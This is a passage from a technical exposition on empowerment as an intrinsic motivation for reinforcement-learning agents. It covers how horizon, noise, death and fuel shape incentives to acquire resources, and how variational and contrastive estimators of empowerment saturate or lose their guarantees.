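| 82 | 1,805 (10.82 bits) | 1,805 (10.82 bits) |

An agent with a 5-step measure prefers the open floor of a room, since at that range the crossing is no better than any other cramped junction. From 21 steps, the agent prefers the crossing, because it can get into all four rooms from there. From 82 steps, it can get from any cell to any other, so empowerment is the same throughout the building.

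### Central states in the geometry of empowerment

Ji and colleagues proved a general version of the link between empowerment and centrality that also covers noisy worlds. They used their skill-based measure of potential empowerment, with its random stopping time. Each skill gives a probability distribution over the states in which the agent might be when it stops. Let $\mathcal P(s_0)$ be the set of all such distributions that the agent can produce from $s_0$. Their theorem is

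$$E_{\text{pot}}(s_0)=\min_{q}\;\max_{p\in\mathcal P(s_0)} D(p\,\|\,q), \qquad D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_s p(s)\log_2\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

The quantity $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a forecast $q$ fits outcomes drawn from the true distribution $p$. Suppose a forecaster must commit to one forecast of where the agent will stop, and the agent then chooses the behaviour that the forecast fits worst. Potential empowerment is the divergence that remains when the forecaster chooses the best forecast. Geometrically, the best forecast is the centre of the set, and empowerment is its radius. Ji and colleagues also show that every skill in an optimal collection lies at this distance from the centre.

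In a simple world from their proofs, each of four skills takes the agent in one step from the starting state to a different state, which it can never leave. Whichever skill it uses, the agent has probability $1-\gamma$ of stopping before it moves. The best forecast therefore puts probability $1-\gamma$ on the starting state and $\gamma/4$ on each of the four destinations. Every skill has a divergence of $\gamma\log_2 4$ from this forecast, so the empowerment of the starting state is 1 bit when $\gamma=0.5$ and 1.9 bits when $\gamma=0.95$.

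Ji and colleagues also interpret empowerment as time saved. If the agent repeatedly starts again from the same state and picks one of the four skills at random each time, it takes an average of $4/\gamma$ attempts to stop at a given destination. With the right skill every time, it takes $1/\gamma$. Committing to the skill cuts the number of attempts to a quarter, a saving of 2 bits on a logarithmic scale. Weighted by the probability $\gamma$ that the agent leaves the starting state at all, this gives $2\gamma$ bits again. (The unit of time here is a complete attempt from the starting state, not a step. Ji and colleagues prove a separate result for an agent that continues from wherever it stopped, but this applies to a modified version of empowerment.)

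On this reading, a state has high empowerment if the choice of skill there makes a large difference to how soon the agent arrives somewhere, as it does at a doorway between two halves of a room. Ji and colleagues computed empowerment in 8 by 8 grids divided by a wall, with an opening either in the middle or in a corner. At $\gamma=0.5$, an effective horizon of about 2 steps, empowerment was high at the central opening, but in the grid with the corner opening it was high in the middle of each half instead. At $\gamma=0.95$, or about 20 steps, it was high at the opening in both grids. The corner opening thus gains importance with a longer horizon, like the crossing in the four-room building.

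Ji and colleagues also tested whether an agent would pick up a tool. The agent started at the bottom of a hallway in a 5 by 5 grid, with a key at the top, four squares away. It could enter certain parts of the grid only when it had the key, and it could put the key back where it found it. Both the measure and the policy had a discount factor of 0.99. The most empowered state was being at the centre of the grid with the key, and the trained agent went up the hallway, took the key, and returned to the centre.

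This is direct evidence that seeking potential empowerment can lead an agent to acquire something, but the test was easy. Getting the key took only a few moves, compared with an effective horizon of about 100 steps. The agent also had no other use for its time, and no one else could take the key.

### When the horizon covers the whole world

With a fixed horizon in place of a discount, the same kind of agent might have no reason to pick up the key. Consider a finite deterministic world where the agent can get from every state to every other, the sensor reports the full state, and the agent can wait without changing anything. Let $L$ be the longest of all the shortest paths between two states, and let $n$ be at least $L$. To end in any chosen state $v$, the agent takes the shortest path there and waits for the remaining steps. Every state is therefore within reach, whatever the starting point:

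$$E_n(s)=\log_2|S| \quad\text{for every } s, \text{ once } n\ge L$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states. (The agent has to be able to wait because it might otherwise arrive too early and be unable to stay.) Empowerment has then reached saturation: it is at its maximum everywhere and no longer distinguishes between states.

In the maze, 100 steps are enough to get from any cell to any other, as Salge and colleagues note, so empowerment is $\log_2 100$, or 6.64 bits, in every cell. The best cell already has 6.41 bits at 10 steps, so a longer horizon can add only 0.23 bits there and mostly raises the empowerment of the worse cells. In *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, a 32-step empowerment map of a small gridworld is already mostly uniform, which is why Schneider and colleagues turned to a discounted sum over horizons.

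Saturation comes sooner if the states are only a few steps apart. In the scale-free graph, almost every node is within a few steps of any other because a few nodes are heavily linked. Anthony and colleagues tried horizons of up to 7 steps, and at the longer ones almost all nodes had equal empowerment. They called a world "boring" if an agent can do anything it wants from any position. They recommended starting with the smallest $n$ and raising it only if the agent's choices make no difference within that horizon.

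Salge and colleagues describe the same effect for sensors that distinguish too much. If a sensor reports every action the agent has taken, every sequence of actions produces a different reading. With five actions, $n$-step empowerment is then $n\log_2 5$ bits in every state, so the map is flat at every horizon. Salge and colleagues call both kinds of flattening the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after beings who know everything and can do everything, and so have no reason to prefer one situation to another.

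Now suppose a hall has 5 cells, with a key at one end, and the key opens another 20 cells. The agent can be in any of 5 positions without the key and any of 25 with it. The world therefore has 30 states, assuming the sensor reports both the agent's position and whether it has the key.

If the agent can return the key to its hook, it can get from any of the 30 states to any other. With a long enough horizon, empowerment is therefore $\log_2 30$, or 4.91 bits, whether or not the agent is holding the key. An agent that maximizes empowerment at such a horizon has no reason to pick the key up.

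If the agent can't put the key down once it has taken it, the preference is reversed. Without the key, the agent can still reach all 30 states. With it, only 25 remain, and empowerment falls to 4.64 bits. For $N_0$ states without the key and $N_1$ with it, the loss from taking the key is

$$\log_2\frac{N_0+N_1}{N_1}=\log_2\Big(1+\frac{N_0}{N_1}\Big)$$

The loss from taking the key shrinks as the key opens more space, but it never disappears. The measure is therefore higher if the agent leaves the key on its hook forever and keeps the option of taking it. If the sensor reported only position, the agent could reach 25 positions whether or not it took the key, so it would be indifferent. Near the locked door, a 5-step measure can still be higher when the agent holds the key.

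The same reasoning applies to anything an agent might acquire. If the agent can get from $s$ to $s'$ in $k$ steps, every state within $n$ steps of $s'$ is also within $n+k$ steps of $s$. In a deterministic world, therefore,

$$E_n(s')-E_n(s)\;\le\;E_{n+k}(s)-E_n(s)$$

An errand of $k$ steps can raise empowerment by at most the amount that extending the horizon by $k$ steps would have raised it at the start. If the number of states reachable from the start grows as it does on the open grid, a 10-step errand can add at most 2.98 bits to 5-step empowerment, 0.27 bits to 100-step empowerment and 0.03 bits to 1,000-step empowerment. The limit shrinks because a measure with a long horizon already includes nearly everything that the errand could make possible.

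The limit is weaker when the number of reachable states grows exponentially. If that number doubles with every step, a 10-step errand could add up to 10 bits at any horizon, though no finite world can sustain that growth. In a finite world where the agent can wait without changing its state, a sufficiently long horizon includes every state the agent could reach. No errand can then increase its empowerment, but an irreversible step can reduce it.

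### Discounting, noise, death and fuel

These results depend on a fixed horizon, a deterministic world and no penalty for waiting. Changing any of these can restore the agent's reason to acquire things.

A discount makes delay matter. With a random stopping time, an agent heading for a state $d$ steps away is still on its way when it stops with a probability of about $(1-\gamma)d$, if $\gamma$ is close to 1. These interruptions make the outcome less certain. When the agent can get from any state to any other and can wait, working out the largest term gives

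$$E_{\text{pot}}(s)\;\approx\;\log_2|S|\;-\;(1-\gamma)\log_2\!\Big(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big)\,\bar d(s)$$

where $\bar d(s)$ is the average number of steps from $s$ to all the states. So even a very long discounted horizon leaves some slope on the map, and the peak is where the average distance is smallest.

This explains why Ji and colleagues' agent picks up the key even though its effective horizon far exceeds the width of its world. The states in which it has the key outnumber the rest, since they include the extra squares, and an agent already holding the key can reach most of them sooner. But the advantage is small and shrinks as the horizon grows. If holding the key brings the average state 3 steps closer, it adds about 0.2 bits at $\gamma=0.99$ and 0.03 bits at $\gamma=0.999$.

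A planner may still add up many such small advantages. If it discounts its own future at the same rate as the measure, an advantage of 0.2 bits per step adds up to about 20 bits over an effective horizon of 100 steps, and 0.03 bits per step adds up to about 30 bits over 1,000 steps. The total incentive increases slightly, but only because the planning horizon has grown too. If the planning horizon is fixed, lengthening the measurement horizon weakens the incentive.

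Noise can make having something more valuable than being able to fetch it. For example, suppose an agent is in a lobby that leads to 16 locked rooms, and its sensor reports only which room it is in. If it holds the key, it can end up in any room or stay in the lobby, so it has 17 possible outcomes and an empowerment of 4.09 bits. If it first has to fetch the key, and one time in ten the key falls down a drain and leaves it stuck in the lobby, its empowerment is only 3.6 bits. A longer horizon doesn't close this gap, because the agent can't recover a lost key. The same applies if someone else might take the key first. In either case, an agent with a long measurement horizon has good reason to secure the key early.

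But another kind of noise evens out empowerment across states. Suppose that at every step there is a 10% chance that a gust carries the agent to a random cell. After 50 steps, the chance that no gust has moved it is about 0.5%. Its starting cell then hardly affects where it ends up, so 50-step empowerment is almost the same everywhere.

Death changes the results because it is irreversible and leaves the agent with zero empowerment. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) argues that an empowered agent should also avoid paths likely to reduce its later options. But if a deterministic world has 100 living states that the agent can move between freely, plus death, every living state has a long-horizon empowerment of $\log_2 101$, or 6.66 bits. Dying would reduce this to zero, but the agent has no reason to prefer one living state to another, even a cell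 far from a cliff to one at its edge, as long as it never slips.

When the agent can also die by chance, it has a reason to acquire protection. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of dying at each step, which armour would reduce to 0.1%. If it survives, it can bring about any of 1,024 outcomes, or 10 bits. The agent's empowerment is therefore 10 bits times its chance of surviving to the end of the horizon.

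| Horizon (steps) | Without armour (bits) | With armour (bits) | Gain from armour (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.51 | 9.95 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 3.66 | 9.05 | 5.39 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 3.68 | 3.68 |
| 5,000 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The armour's value rises steeply at first as the horizon grows, because survival over 100 steps is far from certain without it. Over a few thousand steps, the agent will probably die either way, so the armour loses most of its value.

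Consumable goods are the clearest case in which a longer horizon can strengthen the drive to acquire. If an agent on the open grid burns one unit of fuel per move and has nowhere to refuel, it can travel at most as many cells as it has units. Its 5-step empowerment is the same with 10, 100 or 1,000 units, but its 1,000-step empowerment is 7.79, 14.30 or 20.93 bits respectively. An agent using the longer measure therefore has a strong reason not to waste fuel.

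A longer horizon doesn't necessarily give the agent a reason to stockpile. If a can of fuel lies within range and will always be there, the agent's long-horizon empowerment already includes everything it could do after fetching the can. The agent should stay close enough to get back to the can, but it doesn't need to pick it up now. It has a reason to hoard again if the can might leak or another agent might take it.

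Upkeep also gives an agent reason to keep a reserve of food. If it uses one unit per step even while waiting, and there is no food within reach, it needs at least $n$ units to be alive at the end of an $n$-step horizon. With any less, its empowerment is zero, and extra units add nothing if the sensor doesn't detect them. The agent therefore has reason to protect a reserve of exactly $n$ units, one for each step of the horizon. Belikov argues that using energy would also prevent an agent from getting stuck on an easily controlled object, such as a switch with many settings, because it would eventually have to leave to recharge.

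A longer measurement horizon therefore does not necessarily increase the agent's attraction to resources. It can do so when the resources run out or when the agent could lose the chance to get them. If the resources stay available and the world is small enough for the agent to reach all of it, a long enough horizon makes having them no better than knowing where they are.

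## How empowerment is estimated, and how high an estimate can go

The results so far assume that the agent knows its exact empowerment. In practice it usually relies on a learned estimate. Most methods learn a variational lower bound, which in expectation never exceeds the true mutual information and can be far below it. Several common bounds also have a fixed ceiling, and near it further gains in control barely change the estimate.

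Suppose a room has $m$ lamps, each with its own two-position switch, and the agent sets all the switches in one step. It can produce $2^m$ patterns of light, so its empowerment is $m$ bits, and each lamp it acquires adds 1 bit. The methods below give very different estimates for this room when $m$ is large.

### The Barber-Agakov bound

Mutual information is symmetrical, so an agent can measure its control backwards, by how much the outcome reveals about the actions that led to it:

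$$I(A;S'\mid s) = H(A\mid s) - H(A\mid S',s)$$

Here $A$ is the action sequence and $S'$ the outcome. The agent knows $H(A\mid s)$, because it chooses the distribution $\omega(a\mid s)$ from which it draws its actions. The other term is the uncertainty about the actions that remains after the agent has observed the outcome:

$$H(A\mid S',s) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(A\mid S',s)\big]$$

This depends on the true posterior $p(a\mid s',s)$, the probability that $a$ was the sequence that led to $s'$, which the agent doesn't know. Barber and Agakov (2003) replaced it with a learned guess $q(a\mid s',s)$, the decoder. Since $\log p = \log q + \log(p/q)$, the formula becomes

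$$I(A;S'\mid s) = H(A\mid s) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(A\mid S',s)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[D\big(p(\cdot\mid S',s)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid S',s)\big)\big]$$

where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the previous section. It is never negative, so dropping it leaves a lower bound:

$$I(A;S'\mid s) \;\ge\; H(A\mid s) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(A\mid S',s)\big]$$

The gap is the expected divergence between the true posterior and the decoder, and it closes only if the decoder is exact.

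In a room with three lamps, an agent that sets the switches at random has $H(A\mid s)=3$ bits. The bound is 3 bits if the decoder always gives the right setting a probability of 1, and 2 bits if that probability is always one half. It falls to zero if the decoder gives all eight settings the same probability regardless of the lamps, and to about -7 bits if it always gives the right setting a probability of 1 in 1,000. A low estimate can therefore mean either that the agent has little control or that the decoder is poor.

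Empowerment is also a maximum over action distributions, so an agent with a perfect decoder still underestimates it if it draws its actions from the wrong distribution. The total shortfall is

$$E(s) - \text{estimate} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[D(p\,\|\,q)]}_{\text{imperfect decoder}} + \underbrace{E(s) - I^{\omega}(A;S'\mid s)}_{\text{imperfect choice of actions}}$$

On the open grid, an agent that chooses 5-step sequences uniformly at random gets 5.07 bits instead of 5.93, even with a perfect decoder. Over 20 steps it gets about 7.1 instead of 9.7. Random walks tend to end near where they started, so the agent rarely sees the far cells it could reach. The gap grows by nearly a bit each time the horizon doubles, which makes long horizons harder to estimate even without decoder errors.

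### Alternating between actions and decoder

Mohamed and Rezende designed their algorithm, known as VIM, to reduce both parts of the shortfall in turn. It trains the decoder on recent experience to predict the action sequence from the starting and final states, one action at a time. Then it holds the decoder fixed and improves the action distribution, for which the best choice has a simple form:

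$$\omega^*(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta u(s,a)}}{Z(s)},\qquad u(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(a\mid S',s)\big],\qquad Z(s)=\sum_a e^{\beta u(s,a)}$$

This makes an action sequence more likely if the decoder can recognize it from its results. The parameter $\beta$ comes from a limit on the entropy of the actions. Mohamed and Rezende added this limit because the maximum may not exist for continuous actions. With $\beta=1$ and an exact decoder, the alternation is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm.

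Substituting $\omega^*$ into the objective gives the estimate $\frac1\beta\log Z(s)$. In a deterministic world with $\beta=1$, each reachable state adds to $Z$ the total probability that the decoder gives to sequences that lead there. This total is at most 1, so $Z$ cannot exceed the number of reachable states. On the open grid, 61 states are reachable in 5 steps, so a decoder that puts 90% of its probability on the right sequences gives $Z = 0.9\times 61 = 54.9$ and an estimate of 5.78 bits.

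The bound depends on $\beta$. If $\beta = 0.5$ and the decoder is perfect, the estimate for the three-lamp room is 6 bits, twice the true value.

Calculating $Z$ by summing over every action sequence would be as slow as exact computation. VIM instead trains networks to make $\log h(a\mid s)+\psi(s)$ match $\beta\log q(a\mid s',s)$, where $h$ is a probability distribution and $\psi(s)$ is the remainder. The empowerment estimate is then $\psi(s)/\beta$. The computation grows linearly with the number of steps instead of exponentially, but the agent's estimate now comes from a regression, which can err in either direction.

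Mohamed and Rezende checked 5-step estimates, learned from 20 by 20 pixel images, against exact values in worlds with no more than 400 states. In a two-room world, the correlation was 1.00 and the $R^2$ was 0.90. These figures suggest a consistent offset or scaling error, which would not change which states are estimated to be most empowered. None of these worlds had anything the agent could move or pick up, because adding objects soon made the exact calculation infeasible.

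### Decoders that identify skills

Two influential methods replace action sequences with skills: *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2017) and *Diversity Is All You Need*, or DIAYN (Eysenbach and colleagues, 2019). The agent draws the skill's code $z$ from a fixed distribution $p(z)$, and the decoder tries to identify $z$ from what happened. The derivation of the bound stays the same:

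$$I(Z;S_+\mid s_0)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{q(Z\mid s_0,S_+)}{p(Z)}\right]$$

The quantity inside the brackets becomes the reward for the skill, so the skill learns to reach states from which the decoder can identify it. *Variational Intrinsic Control* gives the decoder the starting state and the state where the skill ends. DIAYN gives it the states visited along the way and doesn't condition on the starting state, so its score describes a set of skills rather than the empowerment of a particular state.

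If there are $K$ equally likely skills, then $p(z)=1/K$, and since $q$ is at most 1, the estimate cannot exceed $\log K$. The true mutual information can't either, because it is at most the entropy of the skill choice, which is also $\log K$. With 16 skills, the limit is 4 bits, even in a room with 40 lamps and about a trillion patterns of light. A better decoder doesn't raise this limit. Each extra bit requires twice as many skills, so 20 bits would require about a million.

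Skills can also reach this limit even if they take the agent to nearly the same places. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) considers deterministic skills in a deterministic world with continuous positions. If no two skills pass through the same state after the start, the information is $\gamma\log K$, however close together their paths are. With 16 skills and $\gamma=0.99$, it is 3.96 bits whether the paths are a millimetre or a kilometre apart. Garg and colleagues therefore add a fixed amount of noise to the agent's actions, so that the paths overlap unless the skills take the agent to clearly different places.

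Below the ceiling, training the skills can narrow the gap between effective and potential empowerment. *Scaling Empowered Agents* restates a guarantee from *Variational Intrinsic Control* that, starting from an exact decoder, a full round of training never reduces the true information. An exact decoder's score equals the true information. Improving the skills against this fixed decoder cannot lower the score, and retraining the decoder then closes any gap between its score and the true information. The skills may still fall short of the best possible, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions fail with neural networks. Garg and colleagues also warn that an estimate based on the agent's current policy can be a very weak bound on its potential empowerment.

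### Contrastive estimation and its ceiling

If the codes are continuous, there is no fixed number of skills, but the decoder has to spread its probability over infinitely many codes. InfoNCE, which van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018, gets around this by comparing a limited number of candidates. The formula, as given in *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021), is

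$$I_{\text{NCE}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{e^{f(x,y_1)}}{\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{f(x,y_k)}}\right]$$

where $y_1$ is the candidate that really occurred with $x$, the other $K-1$ are random draws, and the network $f$ scores how well each one fits. *Tight Mutual Information Estimation With Contrastive Fenchel-Legendre Optimization* (2021) derives this formula from the Barber-Agakov bound, starting from a decoder that multiplies each candidate's prior probability by an exponential score.

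InfoNCE works like a multiple-choice test. Dividing $e^{f(x,y_1)}$ by the sum over all the candidates gives the probability assigned to the right answer, so

$$I_{\text{NCE}}=\log K+\mathbb{E}\big[\log(\text{probability of the right answer})\big]\;\le\;\log K$$

With 8 candidates, for example, the estimate is 3 bits if the network always gives the correct candidate a probability of 1, and zero if it gives all 8 the same probability.

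This ceiling doesn't matter when there is little information to measure. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021) proves the ceiling but disregards it, because the physical systems it studies contain at most a few bits of information. When the true information exceeds the ceiling, the estimate stops rising. *Skill-aware Mutual Information Optimisation for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) predicts that a powerful network will reach about $\log K$ after a few rounds of training. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) finds that the error then grows by as much as the true information does, because the estimate stays the same.

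Ji and colleagues' method, Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE), is a recent case. Its codes are points on a sphere, and its network scores the match between a code $z$ and the change from the starting state $s_0$ to a later state $s'$. When fully normalized, the reward for each step of a skill is

$$r=f(s_0,s',z)-\log\frac{1}{K}\Big(e^{f(s_0,s',z)}+\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}e^{f(s_0,s',z_j)}\Big),\qquad K=1{,}024$$

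where each $z_j$ is a fresh random code. This is the same multiple-choice test, so the reward cannot exceed $\ln 1{,}024$, which is 6.93 nats or 10 bits. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits.)

SEE estimates a state's empowerment by drawing eight random codes and averaging the values of the corresponding skills. A skill's value is a discounted average of its rewards, with weights that sum to 1, so an exact average has the same 10-bit ceiling. The value network only approximates that average, so its estimate could exceed the ceiling.

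In the room of lamps, an estimate with 1,024 candidates and an ideal scoring network would be as follows:

| Lamps (true empowerment in bits) | Estimate (bits) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.99 |
| 8 | 7.81 |
| 10 | 9.17 |
| 12 | 9.76 |
| 20 | 10.00 |
| 40 | 10.00 |

Going from 12 lamps to 40 adds 28 bits to the agent's empowerment but only 0.24 bits to the estimate, which has saturated.

How soon an agent's estimated empowerment reaches the ceiling depends partly on its sensor. On the open grid, movement alone gives 9.72 bits of empowerment over 20 steps, which would leave little room for anything the agent acquired. In Crafter, a survival game, Ji and colleagues measured only the agent's control over the 12 features of its inventory, so movement uses up none of the range. A designer can also raise the ceiling, but each extra bit doubles the number of candidates needed, and a 20-bit ceiling would require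 about a million for each reward.

### How much a sample can certify

Changing the formula doesn't remove every limit. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove a result about any method that relies on samples alone. Suppose a method takes $N$ samples of a pair of variables and returns a number that, whatever their distribution, is no greater than the true mutual information with a probability of at least 99%. Then for any distribution and any $N\ge 50$, there is a probability of at least 96% that

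$$\text{certified information}\;\le\;2\ln N+5\ \text{nats}$$

The reason resembles the birthday paradox. Suppose an agent makes $N$ trials and each one ends differently. The number of possible outcomes might be unlimited, or it might be only a few times $N^2$, since $N$ draws from that many outcomes are still unlikely to contain a repeat. The sample looks the same in both cases, so a method that must be valid in both cannot certify much more than $\log N^2 = 2\log N$.

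McAllester and Stratos prove a tighter limit of $\ln N$ on estimates of the divergence between two distributions when one is known and the other is available only through $N$ samples. Mixing a fraction $1/N$ of the known distribution into the unknown one reduces the divergence to $\ln N$ or less. But at least a quarter of the time, $N$ samples from the mixture include none from the added part, so they can't be distinguished from samples of the original distribution. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) restates the limit by saying that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the information being estimated.

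To certify 20 bits, a method needs at least 84 samples under the looser limit and about a million under the tighter one. For 40 bits, it needs at least 86,000 or so under the looser limit and about 1.1 trillion under the tighter one. Having that many samples doesn't guarantee that the method will succeed. For a separate guarantee in each state, an agent would need at least that many samples in every state it compared.

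McAllester and Stratos also tested estimators on artificial data whose true mutual information they knew. They trained each estimator for 3,000 rounds, with 128 new samples in each round. With 128 samples, the InfoNCE estimate can be at most $\ln 128$, or 4.85 nats.

| True information (nats) | InfoNCE | Donsker-Varadhan bound | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.73 | 2.72 | 4.19 |
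| 18.41 | 4.82 | 10.27 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 4.85 | 61.96 | 104.18 |

The Donsker-Varadhan bound has no built-in ceiling:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{p}[f(x)]-\log\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[e^{f(x)}\big]$$

Its weakness is that it averages an exponential, and that average may depend almost entirely on events too rare to appear in the sample. If the sample misses them, the estimate is too high. McAllester and Stratos found the bound highly unstable in practice, and the table shows its best runs, with settings they tuned using the right answer. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) shows that a modified form of InfoNCE behaves much like this bound, or a looser related one, as the number of candidates grows, so removing the ceiling can reintroduce the same weakness.

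The most accurate method in the table learns estimates of two entropies and subtracts one from the other. Each estimate tends to be too high, so their difference may be too high or too low and is not a bound.

An agent is in a better position because it knows how it chose its own actions. It doesn't have to estimate $H(Z)$, only the uncertainty about $Z$ that remains once the outcome is known. If it overestimates that uncertainty, subtracting it from $H(Z)$ gives a value that is too low, which is the Barber-Agakov bound. The theorem about samples doesn't apply, since it covers only methods that assume nothing about the distribution.

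Suppose an agent sets the switches for 40 lamps at random and a decoder reads the lamps. To limit its worst error, the decoder spreads half of its probability evenly over all $2^{40}$ settings. If it reads the lamps correctly in all of 10,000 new trials, a standard confidence interval from McAllester and Stratos certifies just over 38 bits with 98% confidence. With the same number of samples, a method that used no information about the switches could certify at most 33.8 bits, and one that compared 1,024 candidates would still give 10 bits.

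The agent has tried only a tiny fraction of the settings, but the decoder works for all of them because it reads each lamp separately. An agent's estimates can therefore be high even when it has few samples. The number of skills, the number of candidates and the decoder's ability to generalize can limit the estimates much more than the number of samples does.

### Estimators that learn a forward model

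Other methods learn to predict outcomes from actions, and then calculate the empowerment that the predictions imply. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, introduced one called LatentGCE. It treats the world near each state as a linear channel with Gaussian noise:

$$O=G(s)A+\eta$$

Here $A$ is the action sequence, $O$ is the outcome, $\eta$ is the noise, and the matrix $G(s)$ describes how strongly the actions affect the outcome. Few real systems are linear, so networks first translate action sequences and observations into new coordinates in which the relationship is close to linear. Training minimizes the squared error of the predictions, plus the error in translating the coordinates back.

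Gaussian channels have a known capacity. If the noise has a variance of 1, it is

$$E(s)=\max_{\sum_i p_i\le P}\;\frac12\sum_i\log\big(1+\sigma_i^2p_i\big)$$

Each singular value $\sigma_i$ of $G(s)$ measures the agent's influence in one direction. The formula divides the agent's limited power budget $P$ for its actions among these directions, giving more to those where the agent has more influence. This removes the need to search for the best action distribution.

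An empowerment estimate depends on the assumed budget and noise, as well as on the world. If an agent has influence in two directions, with $\sigma_1^2=16$ and $\sigma_2^2=4$, the estimate is 2.39 bits with a budget of 1 and 3.21 bits with a budget of 2. Keeping the budget at 1 but halving the assumed standard deviation of the noise gives 4.11 bits.

Zhao and colleagues present their "unbiased estimator" as an alternative to lower bounds. If the channel is linear and Gaussian, and the budget, noise and matrix are all correct, the formula gives the exact capacity. Otherwise it gives the capacity of the learned model, which may be higher or lower than the agent's real empowerment. For example, minimizing squared error fits the average effect of an action. Two levers with the same average effect therefore get the same entry in $G(s)$, even if one is reliable and the other is erratic, and the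 formula uses the same noise for both.

On a simulated pendulum, LatentGCE produced an empowerment map much like the analytical one, with its peak where the pole stands upright. But Zhao and colleagues rescaled the maps before comparing them, so the comparison shows only that the maps have similar shapes, not that their values in bits agree. The analytical map also relies on a linear approximation and Gaussian noise.

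A forward model can also yield a true lower bound, because

$$I(A;S'\mid s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(S'\mid A,s)}{p(S'\mid s)}\right]$$

and replacing the numerator with a learned model can only lower the average. But the denominator, the overall distribution of outcomes, is also unknown in most worlds. If the agent replaces that with a learned model too, the estimate can end up too high. Garg and colleagues' estimator has a similar problem. It learns where each skill would take the agent from old recordings, without running any of the skills, and then computes the information between skills and outcomes within the learned model. The result still can't exceed $\log K$, but it could be higher than the information that the real skills carry.

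### When an estimate is no longer a lower bound

A decoder gives a valid bound if its probabilities add up to 1, the agent draws its skills from the stated distribution, and the scores are averaged over new trials. Decoder errors only loosen the bound. In practice, agents often break one or more of these conditions.

Suppose the lamps flicker at random, the switches do nothing, and camera noise makes every image slightly different. After 1,000 trials, a large enough decoder could memorize which of 1,024 skills went with each image. If the agent scored the decoder on those same trials, the estimate would be 10 bits, although the agent's true empowerment is zero.

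In Ji and colleagues' simulated robot tasks, the decoder overfit to the skill's starting state. To reduce this overfitting, they trained the decoder only on recent experience and added noise to its input states. A more flexible decoder gave higher empowerment estimates for a four-legged robot called Ant, even though the robot's skills covered less ground. Some of that increase may be real, because tiny movements can carry a lot of information in a simulator with almost no noise.

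SEE also leaves its rewards unnormalized for the first 30% of training, using only the raw score $f$. It phases in the normalizing term over the next 50% and applies it in full for the last 20%. Ji and colleagues do this because the normalizing term discourages exploration. The raw score has no 10-bit ceiling, and the way SEE calculates it makes its average over all possible codes zero. The exact normalizing term is therefore never negative, so leaving it out can only raise the reward.

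The raw and normalized rewards can differ greatly. In the Ant task, the codes lie on a circle. If the robot moves exactly in the direction of the code, the raw reward is 10 times the distance it has moved in the network's internal coordinates. At a distance of 1, the raw reward is 10 nats and the normalized reward is about 2.1 nats, while at a distance of 10 they are 100 and about 3.2 nats. Without complete normalization, the estimates are not lower bounds on empowerment.

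Relabelling experience can make an agent appear to have control it lacks. In the robot tasks, SEE reuses its recordings by picking a new starting point in a past trajectory and replacing the original skill code with the one that fits best in hindsight. If a lamp flickers at random, relabelling could assign every "on" result to one skill and every "off" result to another. The records would then show 1 bit of control, even though the agent has no control over the lamp. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that relabelling introduces bias and makes some skills collapse into one another, and they turned it off in Crafter.

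Another difficulty is the difference between joint and conditional information:

$$I(Z;S_0,S_+)=I(Z;S_0)+I(Z;S_+\mid S_0)$$

Empowerment is the last term. It equals the joint information if the agent picks its skill independently of the starting state, since $I(Z;S_0)$ is then zero. But in the robot tasks, SEE trains its decoder on pairs of states from anywhere in a trajectory, so the skill may already have affected the first state in the pair. Suppose each of four skills takes the agent into a different room and the door locks behind it. A state from the middle of the trajectory already reveals the skill, so the joint information is 2 bits, even if the agent can do nothing more from there.

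Training a decoder on such pairs doesn't by itself invalidate the bound. If the agent then scores the decoder from the true starting state, on new trials with randomly chosen skills, a mismatch can only loosen the bound. The bound can become invalid if the agent instead averages the scores over the mid-trajectory states, because it then counts control it has already used.

Even with a valid formula, the networks the agent uses can be badly wrong. When Ji and colleagues ran VIM on their robot tasks with 30-step action sequences, VIM's estimates were unstable and very large at the start of training.

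## How estimation error changes where the agent goes

An agent can misjudge the empowerment of every state and still behave as if its estimates were exact. If each estimate is 2 bits too low, a greedy agent still picks the same neighbouring state. For a discounting agent, the total for every plan falls by the same $2/(1-\gamma)$ bits, so the best plan remains the best. Multiplying every estimate by the same positive number is just as harmless. (A constant error does matter if the agent can die. Barber-Agakov estimates can be negative, and an agent that collects -2 bits at every step would do best to end its life early.)

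Errors that vary between states are the ones that change where the agent goes.

### When the poorer state looks better

Suppose an agent can move to either of two states, each with four actions. In the unfamiliar state, the four actions lead to four different outcomes, so empowerment is 2 bits. The agent has little experience there, and its decoder gives the right action a probability of only 0.7. The bound is therefore $2+\log_2 0.7$, or 1.49 bits.

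In the familiar state, two of the four actions have the same result, so there are three possible outcomes and the empowerment is $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. The decoder is exact, but the agent chooses its actions uniformly. It therefore observes the shared outcome half the time, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the action, so the estimate is $2-0.5=1.5$ bits.

| State | True empowerment (bits) | Estimate (bits) |
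|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar, four outcomes | 2.00 | 1.49 |
| Familiar, three outcomes | 1.58 | 1.50 |

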